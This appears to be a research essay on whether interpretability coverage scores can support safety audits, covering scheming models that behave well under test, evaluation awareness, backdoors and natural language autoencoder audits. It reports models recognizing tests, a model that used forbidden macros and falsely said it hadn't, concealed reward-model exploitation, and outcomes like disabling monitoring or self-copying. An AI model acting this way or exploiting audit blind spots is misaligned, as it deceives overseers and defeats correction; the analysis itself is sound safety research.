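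### What a small average error guarantees

A small average error does guarantee something, provided that the error can never be negative. Few tokens can then have a large error, because those tokens alone would push the average up. Markov's inequality makes this exact. If the average error is *m*, then for any threshold *t*

share of tokens with an error of at least *t* ≤ *m* / *t*

If the average KL divergence is 0.01, for example, at most 1% of tokens can have a divergence of 1 or more, and at most 0.2% can have a divergence of 5 or more. If an SAE explains 99% of the variance, at most 1% of tokens can have a squared error as large as *V*.

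Markov's inequality applies to squared error and KL divergence, which are never negative. It doesn't apply to the rise in cross-entropy loss, which can be negative because splicing can improve the prediction of some tokens. Suppose splicing raises the loss by 10 on one token in a thousand and lowers it by 0.01 on all the others. The gains almost cancel the damage, so the average rise is only 0.00001 and loss recovered is 99.9999%. Wrongly applying the inequality here would imply that at most one token in a million had a rise of 10, when the true share is one in a thousand.

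The bound covers only the tokens that researchers tested. To extend it to other text of the same kind, they need a statistical margin. If they test *n* independent samples and find no large error, they can be 95% confident that large errors affect fewer than about 3/*n* of all such samples. With 2.1 million tokens, that limit would be about 1.4 in a million. But tokens from one document are not independent, so if we count Gemma Scope's 2,048 sequences instead, the limit is about one sequence in 680.

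A small error also shows only that the copy is close to the original. If the original is dangerous, a close copy is too, and the auditor would still have to recognize the danger among the copy's features.

### When deployment differs from the test

Users will send a deployed model different inputs from the ones in the test data. Suppose that no input is more than *K* times as common in deployment as in testing. Each input's contribution to the average error can then grow by a factor of *K* at most, so the average error in deployment is at most *K* × *m*, and

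share of deployment tokens with an error of at least *t* ≤ *K* × *m* / *t*

With an average error of 0.01 and a threshold of 5, the bound is 0.2% if deployment matches the test data and 2% if *K* is 10. At a *K* of 500, the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. An attacker can easily push *K* higher than that. If a trigger occurs once in a million test tokens and the attacker includes it once in every hundred, *K* is at least 10,000.

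No finite *K* exists for an input that never occurs in the test data. *The limits of black box evaluations* gives the extreme example of a look-up table that holds only the observed output for each input in the test set. The table would reproduce the test results exactly and have no abilities on any other input. Nobody should expect a trained network to behave this way, because trained networks generalize, but we base that expectation on what we know about networks in general, and the test results alone don't justify it.

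A scheming model could choose to misbehave where *K* is largest. Testers have to limit how much harm a model can do during a test, whereas a useful deployment often gives it real access to money or computers. The model could therefore wait for a few situations that are clearly too dangerous to be tests and behave well everywhere else, without having to recognize every test. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* notes that leading models have already behaved differently because they detected an evaluation. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests remain informative about deployment only if their designers allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Both papers are about tests of behavior, but a score from an interpretability method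 depends on the choice of inputs in the same way.

A mathematical proof could cover a whole set of inputs instead of a sample. With 50,000 possible tokens, even a prompt of four tokens has about six billion billion versions, so nobody can check them one at a time. AXRP's episode *40* (2025), an interview with the researcher Jason Gross, discusses how an interpretation, meaning an account of how a model works, can let researchers reason about many inputs at once and write a shorter proof. They could therefore grade an interpretation by the length of the proof and how tightly it bounds the model's performance.

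The unexplained remainder is a much bigger problem for a proof than for an average. Gross, in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, names unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck. Suppose an interpretation leaves out a thousand small terms, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. Without an argument for why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10.

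### Unexplained parts and unforeseen interactions

The same problem arises with a network's parts as with its inputs. In the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Greenblatt argued that if researchers explain only some of a model's components, the others "could contain scheming". How likely the researchers are to miss it depends on how they chose which components to study and how many components would reveal it.

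Suppose researchers explain a random 90% of a model's components. If any one of three components would reveal the scheming, the chance that all three are in the unexplained 10% is about one in a thousand. If only one component would reveal it, the chance of missing it is one in ten. But researchers don't choose components at random. A method that maximizes an average score will tend to account first for whatever affects the most tokens, so a component that matters only in rare situations will come near the end.

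The unexplained part may also be larger than the score indicates. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq conjectures, without an experiment, that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a lot, while GPT-4 might still predict the most common tokens roughly right with the remaining 5%. If he is right, the same score leaves more of the circuits unexplained in a larger model. *Lurking in the Noise* adds that training optimizes the whole network, including the small interactions between features that interpretability researchers treat as noise. This is a reason to expect some of those interactions to be useful to the network, but not to expect them to be dangerous.

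Explaining every component wouldn't be enough either if the danger comes from how the components interact. Greenblatt pointed to John Wentworth's writing and the study of complex systems to explain his doubts about a network translated into a huge readable program. In Wentworth's example, an engineer can understand how a transistor works, how to build a processor out of transistors, and how to program that processor to train a neural network, but still have no idea what the trained network is doing.

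Suppose one feature is active when a model has access to a company's payments, and another when nobody will review its work. Each is active on one token in a thousand, and both look sensible to an auditor. Later layers produce a fraudulent transfer only when both are active, which happens on one token in a million if the features are independent. An auditor who reads examples of either feature will see about a thousand harmless ones for every harmful one. The SAE could still score 100%, because it could reconstruct the activations perfectly, including both features.

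People can build enormous systems such as Linux out of parts they understand, and understand the whole well enough to maintain it, because engineers keep the connections between the parts simple. Greenblatt made an exception for a network with a very clean internal organization, but he thought such a network very unlikely.

### Whether dangerous behavior is likely to be rare

These arguments show that an average score can't guarantee that a model is safe. They leave open whether dangerous behavior in real models is rare, and whether missing it would have little effect on the loss.

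Some misbehavior in current models is common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, and an auditor who read records of such tasks would see it often. A score computed on general web text could miss it, because that text contains few records of a model working on a long task. In this case the auditor could fix much of the problem by computing the score on more relevant data.

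There is also some reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce an elaborate behavior that almost never occurs. Training adjusts a network according to its performance on the training data, so it has little effect on parts of the network that are never active on that data. A rare, elaborate behavior would probably have to rely on abilities that the model also uses for other things, such as planning and predicting what people will do. An explanation with a high score might then include most of those abilities and miss only the cue that combines them. Backdoors are different, because an attacker can train the model on the cue as often as necessary. A scheming model might also need few specialized parts, since it could react to a simple sign, such as access to an unusually powerful tool, without reasoning at length about whether it was being tested.

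The value of auditing ordinary behavior therefore depends on how many dangerous models are dangerous only in rare situations. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also that half of dangerous models can be detected on ordinary inputs by anyone with a thorough enough explanation. If the auditor has such an explanation and finds nothing, the 10% falls to about 5%. If nine in ten dangerous models can be detected this way, it falls to about 1%. A higher score on the same text can't lower the probability further, because the remaining dangerous models look just like safe ones on that text.

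## The view that an audit needs findings more than coverage

An auditor who only wants to find a problem can work with a very incomplete picture of the model. In the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Habryka imagined asking a model an innocuous question related to escaping human control and seeing its neurons for murder and deception activate. He accepted that this check would miss most forms of deception because its coverage is bad, but thought it would still be a helpful warning sign.

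Greenblatt, who had argued for the 99% threshold, also thought that evidence of deception could be much easier to get than evidence against it. If interpretability worked well, it could help people write inputs on which a model tries to take over.

The participants disagreed more about whether interpretability is the best way to get such findings. Shlegeris thought simpler methods, such as asking the model questions, were reasonably likely to work. Greenblatt would train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to recognize murder and deception, and then check whether it responds at suspicious moments. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, though he would trust an SAE feature somewhat more if he could find one. If findings matter most, a partial interpretation should be compared with tools that find the same things with less work, and a fuller interpretation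 may not be worth the extra effort.

Nanda later moved further toward this view. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he gave up his belief that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He was more hopeful about using it to demonstrate misalignment, but thought we would learn little from a failure to do so. He recommended a portfolio of imperfect defenses, in which even a method that misses a lot is useful if it misses different things from the others. Two checks that each miss 30% of problems will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, and 30% if they miss the same problems. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

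### Whether deception would show up in the large circuits

A partial interpretation can reveal deception only if some of the deception is in the part it covers. Two commenters on Steiner's forum post *Take 1* (2022) disagree about how likely that is. Steiner argues that people will never understand an advanced AI in fine detail, because a network's many weak connections matter to its performance. On this view, auditors would most easily find the biggest and most obvious bad behavior, but could guarantee nothing about the smaller computations.

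The commenter beren replied that models probably follow a Pareto principle, with 20% of the circuits accounting for 80% of what the model does. He argued that anyone who understood those circuits would have a good chance of catching deception, because deception needs large-scale coordination across the network.

Coordination among circuits would make a deceptive behavior easier to find. Suppose, for illustration, that the behavior uses ten circuits and researchers understand a random fifth of all the circuits in the model. They would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of understanding at least one of the ten, compared with 20% if the behavior used only one circuit. They would also have to recognize that the circuit contributed to deception.

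Steiner called the Pareto argument misleading. He agreed that researchers could probably find the circuits that do most of the work, if "work" means reducing the loss. But he thought lots of very important cognition goes into the last 0.01 bits of loss, and he was pessimistic about humans understanding it well enough to audit it. In the units used for loss so far, 0.01 bits is about 0.007. If zeroing the activations raises the loss by 10, as in the earlier example, an explanation that left out all of this cognition would still recover 99.93% of the loss.

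Neither commenter offered an experiment, and both could be right. The large circuits might supply general abilities such as planning, while the small part that directs them toward deception is in the last 0.01 bits. An auditor who understood only the large circuits would then see much the same circuits in an honest model. Nanda guessed that deception is in the clean, interpretable part of a network rather than in its long tail of messy heuristics, but said he couldn't be sure.

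### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which announced a change of direction in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now judge its work by "proxy tasks". A proxy task is one that researchers can test on today's models and that resembles a problem they expect with future ones. An example is working out the hidden goal that someone else has trained into a model.

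The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and had found designs that recovered more of the loss for a given number of active features. Looking back, the researchers couldn't say what this improvement showed about what an SAE could do. A perfect score would have been fantastic but seemed highly unrealistic. They learned much more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. They did find SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

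Their main example of success with partial understanding is from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space that they had associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%.

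The most effective vector came from comparing activations on a single pair of prompts. It doesn't rebuild activations, so variance explained can't measure its quality. But the audit still produced evidence that the 0% was misleading. The DeepMind team says the vector may instead have caused the misbehavior because it also contained something related to misalignment, though they doubt it.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the same case to argue for tasks connected to concrete safety goals. The danger is that researchers could get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model thinking something like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Variance explained can also improve without safety improving, but it is at least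 easier to see what success would mean for a task.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described a method that Anthropic had already used in audits. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but the compressed version is ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths.

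It has two halves, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates the original activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared error and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error.

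This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both halves on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. After this stage, the NLAs explained about 30 to 40% of the variance. Further training raised that to 60 to 80%, so at least a fifth remained unexplained. Each NLA also reads only one layer.

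Many of the descriptions contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that was not in the passage. The researchers found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They could check these statements against the text, but they couldn't do the same for statements about what the model was thinking, so they looked for other evidence before trusting a finding.

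### What the descriptions revealed in real audits

The clearest success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about a distressing situation and mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

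The researchers found the same pattern in four other conversations, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the right language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found some. The examples are strong confirmation because they exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

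In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

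The evidence is weaker for a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In a training task, the model was told not to use macros (a kind of shortcut in code), but it used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading the grader, which the model never mentioned in its output.

To study this kind of reasoning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a toy problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Adding the vector made odd answers much more common. This suggests that the description had captured something that affected the model's choice, but the experiment used a different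 model and a very artificial problem. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The audits also used NLAs to look for cases where a model recognized a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the descriptions showed signs of this in 16% of runs of a test of destructive behavior while coding, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

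Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect whether it does. Steering the model toward the idea of a test made the descriptions mention tests more often, and steering it away had the opposite effect. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic reduced the mentions or left them unchanged in all eleven tests. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to the right thing, but they don't show that 26% is the true rate. The researchers counted the model as aware of being tested in a conversation if even one of 50 randomly chosen descriptions mentioned a test, a rule they call arbitrary. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, the rule would flag about 5% of conversations where the model suspected nothing.

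*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that a description may report reasoning that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points. The objection is strongest when the description is the only evidence. It matters much less for the language switching, where the description was a lead that the training data confirmed.

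### A search for a hidden motive

To find out how often NLAs help an auditor, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Language models are often trained using rewards from a second model, the reward model, which scores their answers. Anthropic first trained Haiku on invented documents about a fictitious research paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. It then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

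The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to Haiku and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting reward models' biases, not just list Haiku's odd habits.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained on general text that didn't include the invented documents. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA had an advantage because its two halves began as copies of Haiku, so they already contained some of what Haiku had learned.

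The NLA was less useful for other parts of the job. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the NLA gave no benefit.

The result also depended heavily on the choice of layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that same two-thirds depth to compare NLAs across three Claude models. An auditor who used it here, without the earlier research, might well have missed the motive.

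### Variance explained and usefulness

The comparison across models gives some direct evidence on whether variance explained predicts how useful an interpretation is. The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested the descriptions on five tasks where they had good reason to know what information an activation should contain. For each model, performance generally improved as training raised the variance explained, though some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86%.

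The pattern was different across models, where the Opus NLA explained the least variance throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that other differences between the models make this hard to interpret. For example, Opus is more capable, so a copy of it may write better descriptions from a poorer reading of the activation. The comparison shows that an auditor can't rank tools for different models by variance explained alone, but it doesn't show that a low score is harmless.

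Even for a single model, a higher score can come with worse descriptions. In some early experiments that did not start from the summaries, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. In the main experiments, writing quality declined steadily during training, and the share of false statements stayed roughly the same. Rewriting a description to remove its contradictions made the text more coherent but substantially lowered the variance explained. The reconstructor could apparently use material that would only confuse a human reader.

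### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Let *s* be the chance that an audit reports a problem if the model has one, and *f* the chance that it reports one if the model doesn't. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of a problem after a finding = earlier odds × *s* / *f*

odds of a problem after finding nothing = earlier odds × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

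Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion and *f* is 1%:

| Chance of detecting a real problem (*s*) | Suspicion after a finding | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

If *s* is 15%, about the rate that agents with an NLA reached without the training data, a finding would be a serious warning, but finding nothing would hardly change the auditor's mind. Corroboration strengthens a finding by lowering *f*, but it doesn't make an audit that finds nothing more reassuring. Such an audit is reassuring only if *s* is high.

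The same table applies to Greenblatt's estimate that interpretability was unlikely to shift his odds against scheming more than tenfold. If *f* is low, a tenfold shift after finding nothing requires an *s* of about 90%, far above what those agents achieved.

Repeating the audit would help if the attempts were independent. Fifteen attempts with a 15% chance each would have a 91% chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one false alarm would also rise, from 1% to 14%. In practice, attempts with the same tool tend to fail for the same reasons, so an NLA that reads the wrong layer could miss the motive every time.

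Anthropic's blackmail test shows how easily an NLA can miss something. In the test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the NLA measure detected this suspicion less often than reading the model's own words did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

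Reading every token would take a lot of compute, because the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and real audits often involve longer records. They also warn that the verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor might not be able to describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it.

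For real scheming, nobody knows what *s* is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers can't properly test a detector without examples of genuine strategic deception that they are reasonably confident in. The obvious substitute is a model deliberately trained to misbehave, like Haiku, but Shlegeris saw a problem with this in 2023. If its builders may use only simple training methods, its deception might be easier to detect than real scheming. If they may use any method, they could design the model to defeat the auditor's particular tools, which might then fail the test even if they would have caught a real schemer.

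## The view that coverage should be weighted by what matters

If averages hide the parts of a model that an auditor cares about, one remedy is to weight those parts more heavily in the average. In the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Greenblatt lists a version of this among the ways interpretability might become useful without explaining 99% of a model. Researchers might explain more than 98% of just the components that matter for safety, which should be easier, though he doubts that this would work.

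### The weights in existing scores

Divide a model's activations or behavior into parts, which could be directions, tokens or mechanisms. Let *u*₁ be the fraction of the first part that an explanation misses and *w*₁ the weight of that part, and so on for the others. Then

coverage = 1 − (*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Variance explained fits this formula. The parts are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each direction's weight is the variance of the activations along it.

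These weights can be extremely uneven. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance, because a few entries become enormous at certain tokens. SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly. In Qwen-2.5-7B they explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance in all the other directions. Earlier research links the huge entries to how the model directs its attention, so the dominant direction isn't useless. But it gets most of the weight because of its size, not because anyone judged it that important to an audit.

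Choosing which tokens to test also weights them, because a token left out has a weight of zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

For loss recovered, the parts are tokens. A token's weight is how much zeroing the activations raises the loss at that token, and *u* is the rise from splicing divided by the rise from zeroing. (The weight is negative if zeroing improves the prediction.) A token's meaning doesn't affect this calculation, so failing to predict a comma counts as much as failing to predict a command that deletes a company's files, if the loss rises equally.

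### How squared error relates to predictions

A standard approximation connects the two kinds of weight. Let *δ* be the reconstruction error at one token. If *δ* is small, the KL divergence between the intact and the spliced predictions is

KL ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*Gδ*

Here *G* is the Fisher information matrix, carried back from the output to the layer where the splice happens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build it in *FishBack* as *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*, where *J* records how a small change in that layer's activation alters the final layer's activation, and *H* records how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to changes in the final layer's activation. The formula has no term linear in *δ* because KL divergence is never negative and is zero when there is no error.

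The formula is easier to read if we measure the error along a suitable set of perpendicular directions:

squared error = *δ*₁² + *δ*₂² + *δ*₃² + …

KL ≈ ½ (*λ*₁*δ*₁² + *λ*₂*δ*₂² + *λ*₃*δ*₃² + …)

Each *λ* measures how sensitive the predictions are to errors in that direction. If all the sensitivities were equal, squared error would be proportional to the effect on predictions. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) makes that assumption in a related problem, the errors from rounding a model's weights (its learned numbers, not the importance weights discussed here).

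The assumption is badly wrong for activations. Wang and colleagues calculated *G* exactly for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries. The sensitivities fell more than a millionfold within the first few hundred directions, and the effective number of directions was between 2% and 17% of the total, depending on the layer. Two errors of the same length can therefore differ a millionfold in their effect on the predictions.

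The approximation also applies to the average rise in loss if the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next, because the average rise then equals the average KL divergence. But *G* changes from token to token, so no fixed set of weights on directions would turn variance explained into loss recovered. The formula also holds only for small errors, which may include those from a good splice but not the large change made by zeroing an activation.

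For larger changes, researchers can add up the effect along a path. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, took 200 invented messages from bank customers and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the ordinary distance between two versions had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with how much the model's prediction changed. Distance measured with the Fisher matrix along the path between them had a correlation of 0.84. The study examined changes to prompts, not SAE errors, but it shows that ordinary distance can be a poor guide to how much a model's prediction changes.

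Computing *G* for a large model takes a lot of compute. mongoobi (2026), in *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?*, suggests a measure that takes less, the average of (*g*·*δ*)², where *g* is the gradient, which lists how sensitive the loss is to each entry of the activation. If the next tokens follow the model's probabilities, this average equals the average of *δ*ᵀ*Gδ*, so there is no need to construct *G*.

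The post follows up on the research log about the two Pythia models. With ten times as much SAE training, the larger model's SAE no longer did worse on the loss-based score, but it led by only 0.009 on that score, compared with 0.096 in variance explained. mongoobi suspects that the different weights explain the mismatch.

### One explanation, three scores

Suppose a model has two mechanisms. The first carries 99% of the variance, and researchers have explained it completely. The second carries 1%, and they haven't explained it at all. Now multiply the second mechanism's weight by some factor because it matters more to safety:

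| Factor for the second mechanism | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 / (99 + 1) | 99% |
| 10 | 99 / (99 + 10) | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99 / (99 + 1,000) | 9% |

The explanation is the same in every row. An auditor who thinks the second mechanism is somewhere between ten and a thousand times as important per unit of variance can conclude only that coverage is between 9% and 91%. It would be more useful to report the fraction explained for each mechanism, or for each group if there are thousands, and let readers apply their own weights.

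### Where other weights could come from

*Null importance* (2026), a paper on statistics and machine learning, points out that a feature can be important because it is associated with an outcome, improves a prediction, changes what a model computes, or causes something, and it doesn't choose one of these as the correct definition. Proposals for weighting coverage also differ in what they treat as important, and some have nothing to do with harm. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give less weight to entries of the activation that mix more features together, because errors there interfere with recovering the original features. That may produce a better sparse autoencoder, but it wouldn't give dangerous features more weight.

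An auditor could start from loss recovered and replace next-word prediction with chosen outputs, such as the probability that the model uses a payment tool. Let *q* be the gradient of that output. An error *δ* changes the output by about *q*·*δ*, so (*q*·*δ*)² can serve as the weighted error. Wang and colleagues use a gradient of this kind to change a verb from "run" to "runs" while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAE features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, selects some features by their estimated effect on the output and reports that this was essential for finding the ones that mattered to the model's computation.

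Weighting by rarity aims to stop common inputs from dominating. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, train SAEs with a tilted average, which gives more weight to the inputs with the largest errors:

tilted average = (1/*t*) × log(mean of e^(*t* × error))

As *t* approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary mean. As *t* grows without limit, it becomes the largest error. Suppose 999 tokens have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 10:

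| Tilt *t* | Tilted average |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9.3 |
| Without limit | 10 |

A tilted average gives more weight to inputs that the SAE handles badly, and these aren't always rare or dangerous. A page of random characters could dominate the average. It also can't include inputs that are missing from the data, so Muhamed and colleagues combine it with a search for relevant text, though someone still has to choose the subject. In one experiment they started from 9,200 tokens of physics writing, retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from a general collection, and trained an existing SAE further on those. They did the same for toxic language.

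Weighting by severity of harm is closer to what an auditor wants. The natural weight is the probability of a situation multiplied by the damage that could follow. A fault that costs $10 in one conversation out of a hundred has an expected cost of 10 cents per conversation. A fault that costs $10 million in one conversation out of a million has an expected cost of $10 per conversation, so it should get a hundred times the weight.

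Researchers already rate features for safety, though not to calculate coverage. *SAFER* (2025) scores a reward model's SAE features by comparing their activity on contrasting examples, then asks GPT-4o to judge how relevant the top features are to safety. GPT-4o rated them significantly higher than randomly chosen features. But such ratings apply only to features the SAE contains, so they can't provide a weight for the unexplained remainder, which a weighted measure of coverage needs.

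Weights could also come from comparing a weak model with a strong one. Shlegeris objected that if we score an explanation by how much of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 it covers, we only rescale the average. His objection doesn't apply if we weight each token by the gap in loss at that token. Suppose a weak and a strong model do equally well on 99 easy tokens, and the weak model's loss is higher by 5 on one hard token. Explanation A raises the strong model's loss by 0.02 on each easy token and by 1 on the hard one. Explanation B raises it by 2.98 on the hard token and doesn't change it on the others. Both add 2.98 in total, against a gap of 5, so both score about 40% on the rescaled average. With the new weights, only the hard token counts, so A scores 80% while B still scores about 40%.

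This gives more weight to abilities that the weaker model lacks, which may be where new dangers are. But it would miss dangers that both models share and give a lot of weight to harmless skills such as recalling obscure facts.

Finally, an auditor could consider only the worst case and define coverage as one minus the largest *u*. In the example with two mechanisms, that gives 0%. The auditor doesn't have to estimate relative importance, but must still decide which parts or inputs to include. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) warns that SAEs may omit significant features that are entangled with others, and one such omission would bring the score to zero. But nearly every current SAE probably fails badly on some token, so they would all score close to zero and the auditor couldn't use the measure to tell which was better.

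### Whether auditors must know the danger in advance

The main objection to weights is that setting them requires already knowing what the audit is meant to find. An auditor who knew that the second mechanism deserved a factor of 1,000 would already have found the dangerous part of the model. Kovarik made the same point about inputs, arguing that nobody can tell which ones matter.

Auditors can list harmful outcomes, such as a model transferring money without approval, switching off monitoring or copying itself to an outside server, without knowing what would cause them. They can choose one of these outcomes, calculate its gradient *q*, and weight each error by (*q*·*δ*)². Because *δ* is the unexplained part of the activation, this gives more weight to errors that affect the outcome, even if no feature represents what was missed.

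This reply works fairly well for harms that consist of a recognizable action. It still depends on the inputs, because a gradient describes only small changes around what the model is doing on a given input. If a backdoor is triggered by a phrase that the input doesn't contain, the probability of a fraudulent transfer may be practically zero, and errors in the relevant directions will hardly change it. The auditor would at least have to test situations in which the model has access to money.

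Some harms are much harder to recognize from the output. The researcher Sam Marks describes the difficulty in a comment on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "humans believe this statement". People can label only statements whose truth they think they know, so the two features agree on every labeled example. Weights based on those labels could fall on the wrong feature, and the auditor would then miss the cases where the features differ because people are mistaken.

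Marks thought that even a rough understanding of the model might help. If one feature depends on others that look related to social reasoning, it is more likely to be the one that represents human beliefs. Or an auditor could accept a statement as true only when every candidate feature indicates that it is true. Partial explanations can therefore improve the weights, but the auditor then has to partly interpret the model before deciding what a good interpretation should cover.

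A list of outcomes will also have gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety. Gaps matter most if researchers use the weights to train an SAE as well as to score it. In a toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a tiny network had to squeeze 32 features into 8 numbers, and each feature's error had 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the ten with the lowest weights entirely, including one with about a tenth of the top weight. An SAE has far more room, but if researchers underestimate a danger by a factor of ten, the SAE could still drop the relevant feature.

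However, different harms probably depend on some of the same general abilities, such as predicting what people will do, so an explanation that covers the listed harms well might also cover part of an unlisted one. The amount of overlap has to be measured, and it could differ between models.

### Whether dangerous parts can be explained alone

Greenblatt himself worried that researchers would find it very hard to explain the safety-relevant components to 98% without understanding the others. A component's role depends on what its inputs mean and how later components use its output. If each component draws on five others, tracing one back three steps can involve up to 155 more. Giving those components a weight of zero would raise the score, but it wouldn't make the important component easier to understand.

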